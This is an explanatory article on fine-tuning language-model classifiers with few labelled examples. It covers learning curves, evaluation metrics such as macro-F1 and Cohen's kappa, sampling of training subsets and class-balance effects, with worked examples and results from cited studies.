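# Fine-tuning language models on fewer labelled examples: how to measure and judge data-efficiency claims

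## What it means to say that fewer examples are enough

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on examples of one task. In classification, each example is a text with a label, which is the class it is said to belong to. A support ticket, for instance, might be labelled with the department that should handle it. Labelling takes time and money, so anyone building a classifier wants to know how few labelled examples are enough. Some published answers are surprisingly low, but a claim like "500 examples did as well as 100,000" can describe several different experiments, and in some of them the number of examples had little to do with the result.

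### From a pretrained model to a test score

A language model is first pretrained to predict missing or following words in a very large body of unlabelled text. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) adapted one such model, ModernBERT-large, into a support-ticket classifier called Laya. ModernBERT-large has about 395 million weights and is an encoder, meaning that it turns a text into numbers that represent it and doesn't generate text. Laya reads a ticket, a question such as which department should handle it, and the possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer.

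At each step of fine-tuning, the model classifies a batch of tickets, a loss function measures how far its probabilities are from the labels, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This adjustment is called an update. Khan and Misri used 64 tickets per update and went through the training set four times, which took 160 updates for their largest training set.

They let every weight change, which is full fine-tuning. The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

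$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows (a constant also scales the product). For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and $r = 16$, that means training 32,768 numbers instead of about a million.

LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. In 72 matched comparisons in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), full fine-tuning always reached an equal or lower loss, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of the improvement. Some reported gaps between the two methods come from poor settings. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell safe from unsafe chatbot requests. Full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points ahead at conventional learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update), but on their encoder the gap closed when they searched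 for both methods' learning rates in the same way.

A search like that needs its own data, so researchers split labelled examples into three separate sets. They use the training set to update the weights, the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate or when to stop training, and the test set to measure the finished model. The test set should not influence any earlier decision, because when someone picks a setting for its high test score, part of that score is luck. Khan and Misri had 2,818 labelled examples for training and another 1,065 for testing. Laya answered 69.4% of the test items correctly before fine-tuning and 86.9% after fine-tuning on all 2,818 training examples.

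### What the score measures

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test tickets report a hardware failure, and the task is to identify them. The counts below come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026); the tickets are added for illustration.

| | Model answers "hardware" | Model answers "other" |
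|---|---|---|
| Truly hardware (100) | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Truly other (900) | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

| Metric | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.890 |
| Precision: how many "hardware" answers are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.471 |
| Recall: how many hardware tickets the model finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 |
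| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.593 |

A rule that answers "other" to every ticket would get 0.900 accuracy here, beating the model while finding no hardware failures at all.

Macro-F1 guards against this. It computes F1 for each of the $K$ classes in turn and averages them with equal weight:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{F1}_k.$$

F1 for "other" is 0.936, so the model's macro-F1 is (0.593 + 0.936) / 2, or 0.765. The lazy rule gets 0.474. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that some papers use "macro-F1" to mean the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. That formula gives 0.782 on these counts, and on other counts the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5.

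Cohen's kappa takes the other route and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.890, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. How often each answer occurs in the labels and in the predictions determines $p_e$, which is (100 × 170 + 900 × 830) / 1,000² = 0.764. Kappa is therefore 0.126 / 0.236, or 0.534. For the lazy rule, it is exactly 0. The same formula measures how well two labellers agree if a second person's labels replace the model's predictions.

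The choice of metric can change what a comparison appears to show. *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with logistic regression, a much simpler method that uses word and character counts. Both were trained on the same 587 labelled emails from one inbox. The language model's accuracy was 0.767 and the logistic regression's was 0.733, a gap of about five emails in a test set of 135. The gap was much wider on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, at 0.581 against 0.406. This is partly because the logistic regression never predicted the two rarest classes, offers and spam. But the test set held only one offer and two spam emails, so two of the class scores in that average depend on three emails. Macro-F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, which makes it noisy when the test set has very few examples of them.

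Precision, F1 and kappa also depend on the class balance of the test set, even when the model's behaviour within each class stays the same. With recall at 0.8 and false alarms on 10% of the other tickets, as in the table, precision would be 0.889 if half the tickets were hardware failures and 0.008 if one in a thousand were. Scores on these metrics are therefore not comparable between test sets with different class balances.

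### The learning curve

Performance plotted against the number of training examples is a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as

$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n \sim P^n}\left[R(A(S_n))\right].$$

$P$ is the source of the examples, $S_n$ is a training set of $n$ examples drawn from it at random, $A$ is the training procedure, and $R$ is the error that the resulting model would make on new examples from $P$. The $\mathbb{E}$ matters: the curve is an average over many possible training sets of each size. A single run at each size gives one wobbly instance of it. (Many engineers also say "learning curve" for a plot of loss against training time, which Viering and Loog call a training curve.)

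In this definition only $n$ varies. Holding $A$ fixed means using the same method to choose the settings and spending the same effort on it. The settings themselves can change, since the best learning rate or number of epochs may depend on $n$. Viering and Loog recommend tuning afresh for each training set.

### Why a small training set can work at all

It is not obvious that a few hundred examples should be able to steer hundreds of millions of weights. The usual explanation is that pretraining has already done most of the work, and Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found a way to measure how much remains. They froze the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $\theta^d$ of $d$ numbers, which a fixed random projection $P$ (here a projection, not a data source) spreads over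 all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta^d).$$

They then looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. On MRPC, which tests whether a model can judge if two sentences mean the same thing, a $d$ of about 200 was enough for RoBERTa-large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights. The smaller and older BERT-base needed about 1,600. They also pretrained a model from scratch and tested it at several points along the way. The $d$ it needed kept falling as pretraining continued, even though pretraining never involved the tasks.

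If a task requires only a small adjustment to what the model already represents, fewer examples should be enough to determine that adjustment. This argument is plausible, but the number of examples a given task needs still has to be measured. The experiment counted trainable parameters, not examples, and MRPC has about 3,700 training examples. The 90% threshold is also lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% is enough to meet it.

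### Four claims that share one wording

**A subset does as well as the whole pool.** This claim means that a single learning curve has flattened. Khan and Misri's curve looks flat near the end, with 87.0% accuracy from 2,108 examples and 86.9% from all 2,818. Such a result can be attributed to the number of examples only if the subset is a random draw from the pool, with the same class balance and the same kind of labels, and both models are evaluated on the same test set. Khan and Misri sampled within each category and answer, and they nested their subsets so that each larger set contained the smaller ones.

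Training time is hard to keep constant when the number of examples changes. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, four passes through the smallest subset, 143 examples, made only 12 updates, compared with 160 for the full pool, so the smaller set also meant less training. Picking the 500 most informative examples changes how examples are selected as well as how many there are, so the result reflects both. A claim that a smaller set works "as well as" the full pool also needs to define that phrase, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish equality. Before their runs, Alderete and colleagues set an equivalence margin, the largest loss they would still count as equal, and then checked whether the whole confidence interval fell inside it.

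**A few labels are enough to beat another method.** In this case, the fine-tuned model's score has passed the other method's, but it may still be rising steeply as labels are added. The other method is often a prompted model, which is a language model given instructions, and perhaps a few examples in its input, but no further training. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) examined how many labelled examples small fine-tuned models need to overtake larger prompted ones. To overtake models given only instructions, they needed about 40 examples for sorting news into four topics and about 4,250 for answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

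The comparison needs a fixed rival and a fixed test set. If the rival is a prompted model, a careless prompt lowers the score that the fine-tuned model has to beat, so fewer examples appear to be enough. If the rival learns from the same labels, its score also changes as the training set grows. Laya led a logistic regression by 21.1 points with 143 examples and by 0.9 with the full pool, and Khan and Misri could not distinguish the smaller lead from zero.

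*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) was an early attempt to express such a difference in examples. It compared two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, one with a newly added classifier layer and one with a written prompt whose blank the model learned to fill. The prompt was worth about 3,500 extra examples on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 282 on RTE, a similar but smaller dataset. On WiC, a test of word senses, the prompted version needed more examples than the classifier version to perform equally well. Both versions were trained at every dataset size, so these figures don't measure the value of prompting without training.

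**A small, careful set beats a large set from elsewhere.** Here both $P$ and $n$ change. For example, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) compares under 500 expert-labelled advertisements with about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. Such a comparison can be what a buyer of labels needs, but it can't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because the labellers, the selection method and the class balance may also differ.

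Separating these explanations requires at least one more training set, made up of 500 random examples from the large source. If a model trained on those matches the one trained on all 100,000, the extra examples did not improve performance, and the small set's advantage comes from its labels or its selection. Having the same experts label a random sample would then help distinguish between those two causes.

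**Adding examples makes the model worse.** This is the strongest of the four claims, because it means the learning curve itself turns downward. Researchers have reported such a fall for a classifier of GitHub issues (bug reports and requests on a software-hosting site). *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects other cases in which more data did not improve performance. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found about 14% of the curves in a large database significantly ill-behaved. That figure should not be applied to fine-tuning, because the learners were mostly classical methods on tabular data, and "ill-behaved" includes curves that always improve but do so in a late jump.

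If performance falls when examples are added, the cause may be the quality of the new examples rather than their number, so they must come from the same source and have labels of the same quality. The fall also has to recur when the experiment is repeated. The smaller of Lucca's two fine-tuned models dropped from 0.785 accuracy with 400 labels to 0.741 with 587, a difference of six emails when averaged over two runs. Yan and colleagues applied a stricter standard. They repeated each training size over many data splits and counted a fall only if it remained significant after correcting for the number of pairs of sizes they compared.

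### Enough for which texts?

All four claims depend on where the test examples come from. The learning curve is defined with training and test examples from the same source $P$, so a good score means that the model generalises to new examples of the same kind. In Khan and Misri's study, for example, one language model wrote all the training and test tickets, using the same categories and answer options. Their 86.9% therefore applies to new tickets from that generator, and they ran no test on real traffic.

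A test of generalisation to another source uses texts from some other $Q$, such as a different company's customers, another year or another way of writing. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, classifies such tests partly by whether the difference occurs naturally or researchers create it by splitting or generating data. The curve for $Q$ may flatten at a different number of examples from the curve for $P$, or may not flatten at all.

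The choice of test data can even change which model performs better. Alderete and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights on about 29,000 labelled requests, and all of them beat a prompted model twenty times their size on test requests from the same collection. On two of three other collections, the trained models did worse than the prompted model, trailing by 8 to 23 percentage points on requests written to trick a chatbot into unsafe answers.

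## How accuracy changes as examples are added

When only the number of examples changes, accuracy usually rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Most recent curves for fine-tuned language models largely flatten between a few hundred and about 5,000 examples. That range is too wide for planning, and the same model's curve can flatten at either end of it depending on the task.

### One pool of support tickets

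Khan and Misri measured the most fully documented recent accuracy curve, for the ticket classifier Laya. For each category and answer, they had the language model Qwen3.8-27B write short messages for which that answer was correct. The same model then picked an answer for each message without being shown the intended one, and Khan and Misri kept only the messages where the two answers matched. This produced 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items, none labelled by a person, covering nine categories such as support topics, hardware faults, urgency and routing in several languages.

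The nested subsets held 5, 10, 20, 35, 50 and 75% of the pool, with at least one example for every combination of category and answer. All runs used the same settings, including four passes over the data, so larger subsets also got more updates. The training program set aside a tenth of each subset to adjust the model's stated probabilities, so the smallest run updated the weights on only 129 of its 143 examples.

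The table shows their results next to those of the logistic regression trained on the same examples. The gain per 100 added examples can be calculated from their figures.

| Training examples | Runs | Laya's accuracy (%) | Gain per 100 added examples (points) | Logistic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 69.4 | – | – |
| 143 | 1 | 74.3 | 3.4 | 52.6 |
| 281 | 1 | 74.6 | 0.3 | 61.8 |
| 564 | 2 | 79.8 | 1.8 | 71.3 |
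| 987 | 1 | 82.7 | 0.7 | 77.8 |
| 1,413 | 2 | 84.8 | 0.5 | 81.8 |
| 2,108 | 1 | 87.0 | 0.3 | 85.0 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 85.9 |

The first 143 examples produced 28% of the total improvement in accuracy. The stall between 143 and 281 examples is probably noise, since two runs at 564 examples that differed only in random seed were 2.3 points apart.

Training on 2,108 examples did as well as training on 2,818, but this doesn't show that accuracy had reached a plateau. The step from 2,108 to 2,818 adds only a third more data. Doubling the data from 1,413 to 2,818 examples raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and if a doubling is worth about two points at this end of the curve, a third more data should add about 0.9. The sampling error of one run on 1,065 test items is about 1 point, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

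Khan and Misri also treat their counts as lower bounds, because they expect real traffic to need more examples. Generated messages for the same answer resemble each other, so a few of them cover much of what the test set contains.

### Seven tasks inside the same curve

The pooled accuracy averages over tasks that behave very differently. Khan and Misri grouped the nine categories into seven tasks:

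| Task | Examples in the full pool | Test items | Accuracy with 5% of the pool | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support topic (12 options) | 1,145 | 270 | 77 | 84 | 89 | 92 |
| Hardware failure | 544 | 115 | 78 | 83 | 89 | 94 |
| Urgency (3 levels) | 148 | 89 | 73 | 84 | 85 | 89 |
| Tickets in JSON, a structured data format | 233 | 76 | 71 | 84 | 90 | 91 |
| Department, several languages | 399 | 346 | 62 | 66 | 74 | 74 |
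| Sentiment, with misleading instructions in the text | 109 | 127 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 96 |
| Negation, lost customers and outages | 240 | 42 | 93 | 93 | 96 | 97 |

With 5% of the pool, Laya reached 97% of its final accuracy on the sentiment task and 78% of its final accuracy on the JSON tickets. Laya already scored 92% on sentiment before any fine-tuning, so it had very little left to learn. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that Laya learned the task from the five examples that make up 5% of its pool.

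The share of the accuracy improvement that a small subset delivers is a more informative measure of data efficiency than the share of final accuracy it reaches. The latter is commonly reported, but it credits the subset with everything the model could do before fine-tuning. On urgency, Laya's accuracy rose from 58% before fine-tuning to 73% with the smallest subset and 89% with the full pool, so the smallest subset delivered about half of the improvement. On the multilingual task, the corresponding figures were 60%, 62% and 74%. With 5% of the pool, Laya reached 83% of its final accuracy on that task but made only about a seventh of its improvement.

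Two features of the design make the per-task results less informative for someone with a single task. First, each model trained on all seven tasks together, so the five sentiment examples came with 138 examples from other tasks, some of which may have helped. Second, several of the test sets are small. Accuracy on JSON tickets fell from 96% with three quarters of the pool to 91% with all of it, a difference of about four tickets.

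### Other models, and labels from people

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) measured how accuracy changed with the number of examples on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and standard benchmarks, mostly classification and question answering. For each task, they fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 randomly chosen examples. On some tasks, accuracy jumped with only 50 examples. On others, it hardly moved at the small sizes and then rose sharply. On most, it had levelled off by somewhere between 2,500 and 5,000 examples.

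The number of examples needed also depends heavily on the target performance. Je and Raffel calculated that labelling 5,000 examples for every task would exceed the number needed by 3,860 on average if the target were 70% of human-level performance, and by 1,699 if it were 95%. The average task therefore needed roughly 1,100 examples for the lower target and 3,300 for the higher one.

These curves are tidier than raw results would be. In the few cases where a model scored worse with a larger training set, Je and Raffel replaced that score with the best one from a smaller set, so none of their curves can fall. They also chose tasks that either had 5,000 examples available or had already reached the maximum with fewer. They separately examined MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and MedMCQA, which has questions from medical entrance exams. Performance on these two datasets did not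 level off near human level, and was still below about 75% of it with 10,000 examples. One would expect this when questions test knowledge, because learning the answer to a question about algebra does little to help a model answer one about philosophy.

Results on clinical notes covered a similar range. *SynthEHR-Eviction* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained six models on 200 to 10,000 mostly synthetic notes to sort them into seven classes of eviction status, such as pending, current and past. Experts had annotated the 308 test notes, some synthetic and some based on real records. Qwen2.5-7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.748 with 200 training notes, 0.853 with 3,000 and 0.912 with 5,000, then dropped to 0.850 with 10,000. On a second task, which covered seven other hardships such as homelessness and lack of food, the same model's macro-F1 rose from 0.75 with 200 notes to a peak of 0.891 with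 about 3,000.

The rise up to 3,000 is large, and Llama 3.1 8B showed it too, going from 0.670 to 0.857 on the eviction task. The peak at 5,000 is less reliable. Yao and colleagues chose 5,000 training notes for their main results, where the same model scores 0.888 on the eviction task, 2.4 points lower than on the curve. They suggest that scores level off either because the synthetic notes cover the important cues early or because later notes mostly repeat earlier ones. If the later notes are repetitive, the generator is the limit, and 10,000 real notes might have kept helping.

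Accuracy curves that combine current models with human labels are still scarce. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) has the best controlled ones, covering five public datasets with 3 to 150 classes. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, on 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples, on 5,000 where the dataset was large enough, and on the full training set. They used five different subsets at each size below the full set. They also trained LoRA matrices for Qwen3.5-4B on 100, 500 and 2,500 examples. With 500 examples, the adapted Qwen model beat the same model without LoRA training on all five datasets.

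The fixed baseline was Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that chooses among stated options without training on the task. DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech and with 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, a set of requests to a home assistant. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request, DeBERTa did not clearly overtake Jev even with all 14,939 training examples.

It would be a mistake to infer from this that hate speech is easy to learn. None of the untrained models scored above 0.514 in macro-F1 on hate speech, so the bar was low, whereas on CLINC150 Jev was within 0.3 points of the fully trained DeBERTa. (Iqbal and colleagues also made the two request datasets easier for every model by offering about 20 options at a time, always including the right one.)

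Smaller experiments show that the effect of adding examples can depend on the dataset even when the model stays the same. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, trained with LoRA on one sarcasm dataset, reached its best F1, 80.3%, with all 1,893 examples. On a second dataset, the same model did best with 500 examples and slightly worse with all 841, which the paper attributes to small-sample variability or something specific to the dataset. On one person's labelled emails, the smaller of Lucca's two models had slowed to gaining less than a point per 100 labels by the time it had 300, and then it got worse.

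The curve also depends on who labels the examples. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), four models trained on 1,497 human-labelled tweets scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than the same models trained on 1,497 tweets labelled by a language model. Increasing the machine-labelled set more than sevenfold, to 11,451 tweets, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The machine labels cost less than 70 cents in total, including the tests to choose the labelling model, so the larger set may still be better value.

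### Nearly flat from ten examples

The most extreme result comes from Pecher and colleagues, who used eight English datasets. Four have two classes and cover film-review sentiment, grammatical acceptability, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The other four have 4 to 14 classes and cover news, questions, voice requests and encyclopedia topics. For each repeat, they made a new split of 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, then increased the training set roughly exponentially from about 10 examples to the full set. They repeated fine-tuning 100 times and most other methods 20 times, and reported the mean macro-F1 with its standard deviation.

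In the study's terminology, *fine-tuning* means adding a new classification layer to a small encoder, BERT or RoBERTa, and *instruction-tuning* means training a generative model to write the name of the right class in reply to a prompt that lists the options. Both are fine-tuning in the ordinary sense. The encoders kept improving over a wide range of example counts, while the instruction-tuned models (Flan-T5, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) scored almost as well with 10 labelled examples as with the full dataset.

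Pecher and colleagues attribute most of the remaining variation to the examples in the prompt. After training, they could include a few solved examples with each test question, and changing those examples affected the score more than changing the number of training examples did.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that a new classification layer's outputs have no meaning at first, so the layer must learn every class from the labelled examples. An instruction-tuned model is given the class names, and if it has already learned what "sports" and "business" mean, ten examples may be enough to teach it the answer format. Le Scao and Rush's finding that a written prompt can be worth hundreds of examples is consistent with this explanation.

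There are two reasons to discount the result somewhat. First, Pecher and colleagues could not rule out that the models had been pretrained on the same datasets, so a model given 10 examples may already have seen many more. Second, they limited Flan-T5, but not Mistral or Zephyr, to 250 updates per pass, because it overfitted badly on larger datasets without the limit. With 4 examples per update and 5 passes, Flan-T5 could process at most 5,000 examples. Its "full data" result on the largest datasets therefore used only a fraction of the data, and its curve was almost bound to be flat at the right-hand end.

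The models are also old. The study first appeared in February 2024, and its current version, which cites work from late 2024, includes no model newer than GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. The finding may well hold for newer models, which tend to follow instructions better, but the numbers shouldn't be applied to them.

### Why the flattening comes at different points

Je and Raffel found that a model's accuracy before fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict how its accuracy will change as examples are added. Tasks with similar starting accuracy needed very different numbers of examples. A low starting score can mean that the model doesn't know the label scheme, which a few examples can fix, or that it lacks the underlying knowledge, which may take thousands of examples to teach.

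They found a better predictor in the gradients. The gradient $g_i$ of example $i$ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to fit that example. Je and Raffel took 32 labelled examples on which the model had low confidence and computed the median similarity between pairs:

$$\text{CoS-Low} = \operatorname{median}_{i \neq j} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert \, \lVert g_j\rVert}.$$

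If the similarity is high, the examples push the weights in the same direction, and a change that fits one of them helps with the others. If it is near zero, each example needs its own adjustment. Across the 30 tasks, similarity had a rank correlation of 0.675 with how early the curve rose, measured by the area under the curve with training size on a logarithmic scale. The average similarity also fell from 0.210 before fine-tuning to 0.108 after 50 examples and 0.095 after 500. This fits an account of the typical curve in which the model first learns what the examples have in common and then has only their differences left to learn. Je and Raffel don't have a theory of why the measure works, though, and with a correlation of 0.675 it still ranks many tasks in the wrong order.

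The wording of the texts can have a similar effect. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) reports near-optimal results with about 600 expert-labelled notes. The classifier was a random forest trained on a language model's numerical representations, so this is not a fine-tuning curve. But the study also found that a simple keyword analysis indicates how steep the curve will be. This makes sense because when a few words are enough to identify the class, a classifier needs few examples to learn them.

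Gaps in pretraining can limit a model's accuracy however many labelled examples are added. On the multilingual routing task, Khan and Misri's logistic regression gained 37 points between the smallest subset and the full pool, reaching 78.3%, while Laya gained 12 and reached 74.5%. The examples evidently contained more that a model could learn than Laya did. Khan and Misri suggest that the cause is Laya's mostly English pretraining, along with a vocabulary that breaks other scripts into many small pieces.

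A model can't learn a class from no examples, so the number of classes matters. A sample of 100 from CLINC150 can cover at most 100 of its 150 classes. Examples per class are therefore usually a better guide than the total, but still not a very good one. Khan and Misri's seven tasks needed from 7 to 82 examples per answer option to come within two points of their final accuracy.

Pecher and colleagues found that encoders needed at most 100 to 200 examples to overtake larger prompted models on most of the datasets with many classes, but up to several thousand on those with two, the reverse of the expected pattern. The two-class tasks included judging grammar and answering questions about a passage, while most of the others involved classifying text by topic or intent. Difficulty and the number of classes varied together in these datasets, and difficulty seems to have mattered more.

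Errors in the test labels also limit how high a curve can go. Suppose a two-class test set has a share $e$ of wrong labels, scattered at random, and the model's true accuracy is $a$. The measured accuracy is then

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a,$$

because the model also gets credit when it and the label are both wrong. With 10% wrong labels, a perfect model scores 90%, and a real improvement from 80% to 90% shows up as one from 74% to 82%. The errors lower the ceiling and also make the whole curve flatter than it should be. If the errors are systematic and the training labels contain the same ones, the opposite can happen, and a model that has learned the labeller's mistakes scores too high.

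Khan and Misri checked how close they were to such a ceiling by having a language model from another family label all 1,065 test items. It agreed with their labels on 96.5% of them. Laya's accuracy was well below that, at 86.9%, and only about 15 of its 140 errors were on items where the other model disagreed with the labels. Bad test labels therefore explain little of the flattening in their curve.

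The hate-speech data may be a different case. With all 15,330 training examples, Iqbal and colleagues' DeBERTa reached a macro-F1 of only 0.703, slightly above the best published result they could find. People often disagree about what is hateful and what is merely offensive, so inconsistent labels could well be limiting the score. Having a second group of people label the test texts would be a cheaper way to check this than collecting another 15,000 training examples.

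## Drawing the training sets and controlling class balance

The way a researcher draws the training sets can also distort a learning curve. If a rare class makes up 4% of the 500-example set and 1% of the 1,000-example set, the model trained on the smaller set may well do better on that class, and the curve will seem to fall. Separately, changing the class balance of the test set can nearly halve a score, even if the model stays the same.

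### Nested subsets, drawn several times

1. Set aside the test set first, as a random sample of the labelled examples, and then the validation set. Neither changes after that, and what remains is the pool.
2. Sort the pool by class and shuffle each class separately, recording the seed.
3. For each training size, take the same fraction from the top of every class's list.
4. Fine-tune a model on each subset and score all the models on the one test set.
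5. Return to step 2 with a new seed, several times over, and average the scores at each size.

Every subset starts at the top of the same shuffled lists, one per class, so each subset contains all the smaller ones. Taking the same fraction of each class, called stratified sampling, keeps the class shares fixed. For plain random sampling, one can shuffle the whole pool together and take the first 100, 250, 500 and so on.

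The shares can't be exact in very small subsets, because the counts have to be whole numbers. Khan and Misri drew Laya's training sets this way and rounded the count for each combination of category and answer, so their 5% subset has 143 examples instead of 141. They also required at least one example per combination. This made no difference in their pool, where the smallest combination had 22 examples, but it would with rarer classes. If a class makes up 1% of the pool, a subset of 20 with one guaranteed example of it has five times the pool's share of that class. The smallest subsets then have a different class balance from the larger ones, so it's worth reporting the class counts at every size.

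With nested subsets, the change in performance from 500 to 1,000 examples measures the effect of adding 500 examples to a particular set. With two independent draws, the change would also reflect differences in the first 500. But a lucky small subset is part of every larger one, so a whole curve can be too high and still look smooth. Only new draws can reveal this, and they are less informative as the subsets approach the size of the full pool. Two random subsets that each contain 75% of the pool share, on average, three quarters of their examples, and at 100% every draw is the same set.

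### Rare classes in a random draw

Suppose that 1% of texts are positive, meaning that they belong to the class of interest. The probability that 100 random examples contain no positive at all is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If 1% of the pool is positive, a random draw of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no positives, a 37% chance of containing exactly one, and a 26% chance of containing two or more. A draw needs 299 examples for a 95% chance of at least one positive. With 500 examples, the expected number is five, but about 93% of draws contain between two and nine, so one 500-example training set can have more than four times as many positives as another.

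Stratified drawing removes variation in class shares, so it suits experiments that measure only the effect of the number of examples. Plain random drawing is better for estimating what labelling the next 500 texts will achieve, because nobody can fix the class shares before knowing the labels.

Building a balanced training set can require labelling many more texts than the set contains. If 1% of texts are positive, a balanced set of 100 contains 50 positives, and finding them by labelling random texts takes about 5,000 labels. A keyword search would require fewer labels, but it finds only the positives that contain the keyword, and these may be easier to classify. A claim that "100 balanced examples were enough" should therefore include the number of texts read to find them.

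### One classifier, two test sets

The hardware-ticket classifier described earlier has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate (the share of negatives it wrongly flags) of 0.10. In this example, both rates stay fixed and only the class mix of the 1,000 test items changes.

| | 40% positive | 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives / negatives | 400 / 600 | 50 / 950 |
| True positives | 320 | 40 |
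| False positives | 60 | 95 |
| True negatives | 540 | 855 |
| Accuracy ($p_o$) | 0.860 | 0.895 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| F1 for the positive class | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Mean of the two classes' recalls | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For Cohen's kappa we also need the agreement expected by chance. On the first test, the classifier answers "positive" 380 times, a share of 0.38, and on the second 135 times, a share of 0.135:

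$$p_e = 0.40 \times 0.38 + 0.60 \times 0.62 = 0.524, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.860 - 0.524}{1 - 0.524} = 0.71,$$

$$p_e = 0.05 \times 0.135 + 0.95 \times 0.865 = 0.8285, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.895 - 0.8285}{1 - 0.8285} = 0.39.$$

The same classifier's accuracy rises slightly on the second test, while its kappa falls by almost half. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and when 95% of the items are negative, two labellers who mostly answer "negative" agree on most items by chance.

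Kappa and F1 fall further as positives become rarer. For the same recall and false-positive rate, Baygin and colleagues calculated that reducing the share of positives from 50% to 0.1% lowers kappa from 0.700 to 0.014 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which computes both metrics for thousands of combinations of prevalence, recall and false-positive rate, reports that F1 keeps rising as positives become more common, while kappa is lower at both extremes. With 90% positives, the classifier above would have an F1 of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.40.

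A kappa of 0.71 from one paper and 0.39 from another may therefore describe equally good classifiers. The average of the class recalls (also known as balanced accuracy or macro recall) avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on the class shares. Opitz notes that the other metrics can also be made comparable by recalculating them as if all classes were equally common. This needs only the recall and the false-positive rate. For any share of positives $\pi$, with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

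$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Someone who expects 5% positives in use can therefore test on a set with 40% positives and convert the result. The enriched set also gives a more precise estimate of recall. In a test set of 1,000 examples, a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points with 400 positives and 5.7 points with 50. The conversion is valid only if the extra positives are a random sample of all positives, so finding them by keyword search would invalidate it here too.

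### A model trained with the wrong class shares

The class balance of the training set affects the model itself, because fine-tuning teaches it how common each class is. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text $x$ is positive are

$$\frac{P(\text{pos} \mid x)}{P(\text{neg} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{pos})}{P(x \mid \text{neg})} \times \frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the text, and the second is the prior odds, which depend only on the class shares. In a training set with 5% positives, the prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. A well-calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, will label a text positive only if the evidence favours that class by more than 19 to 1. In a test set with 40% positives, anything above 1.5 to 1 would be enough, so the model labels too many positives as negative.

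To correct this, multiply the model's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.05/0.95} = \frac{0.667}{0.0526} \approx 12.7.$$

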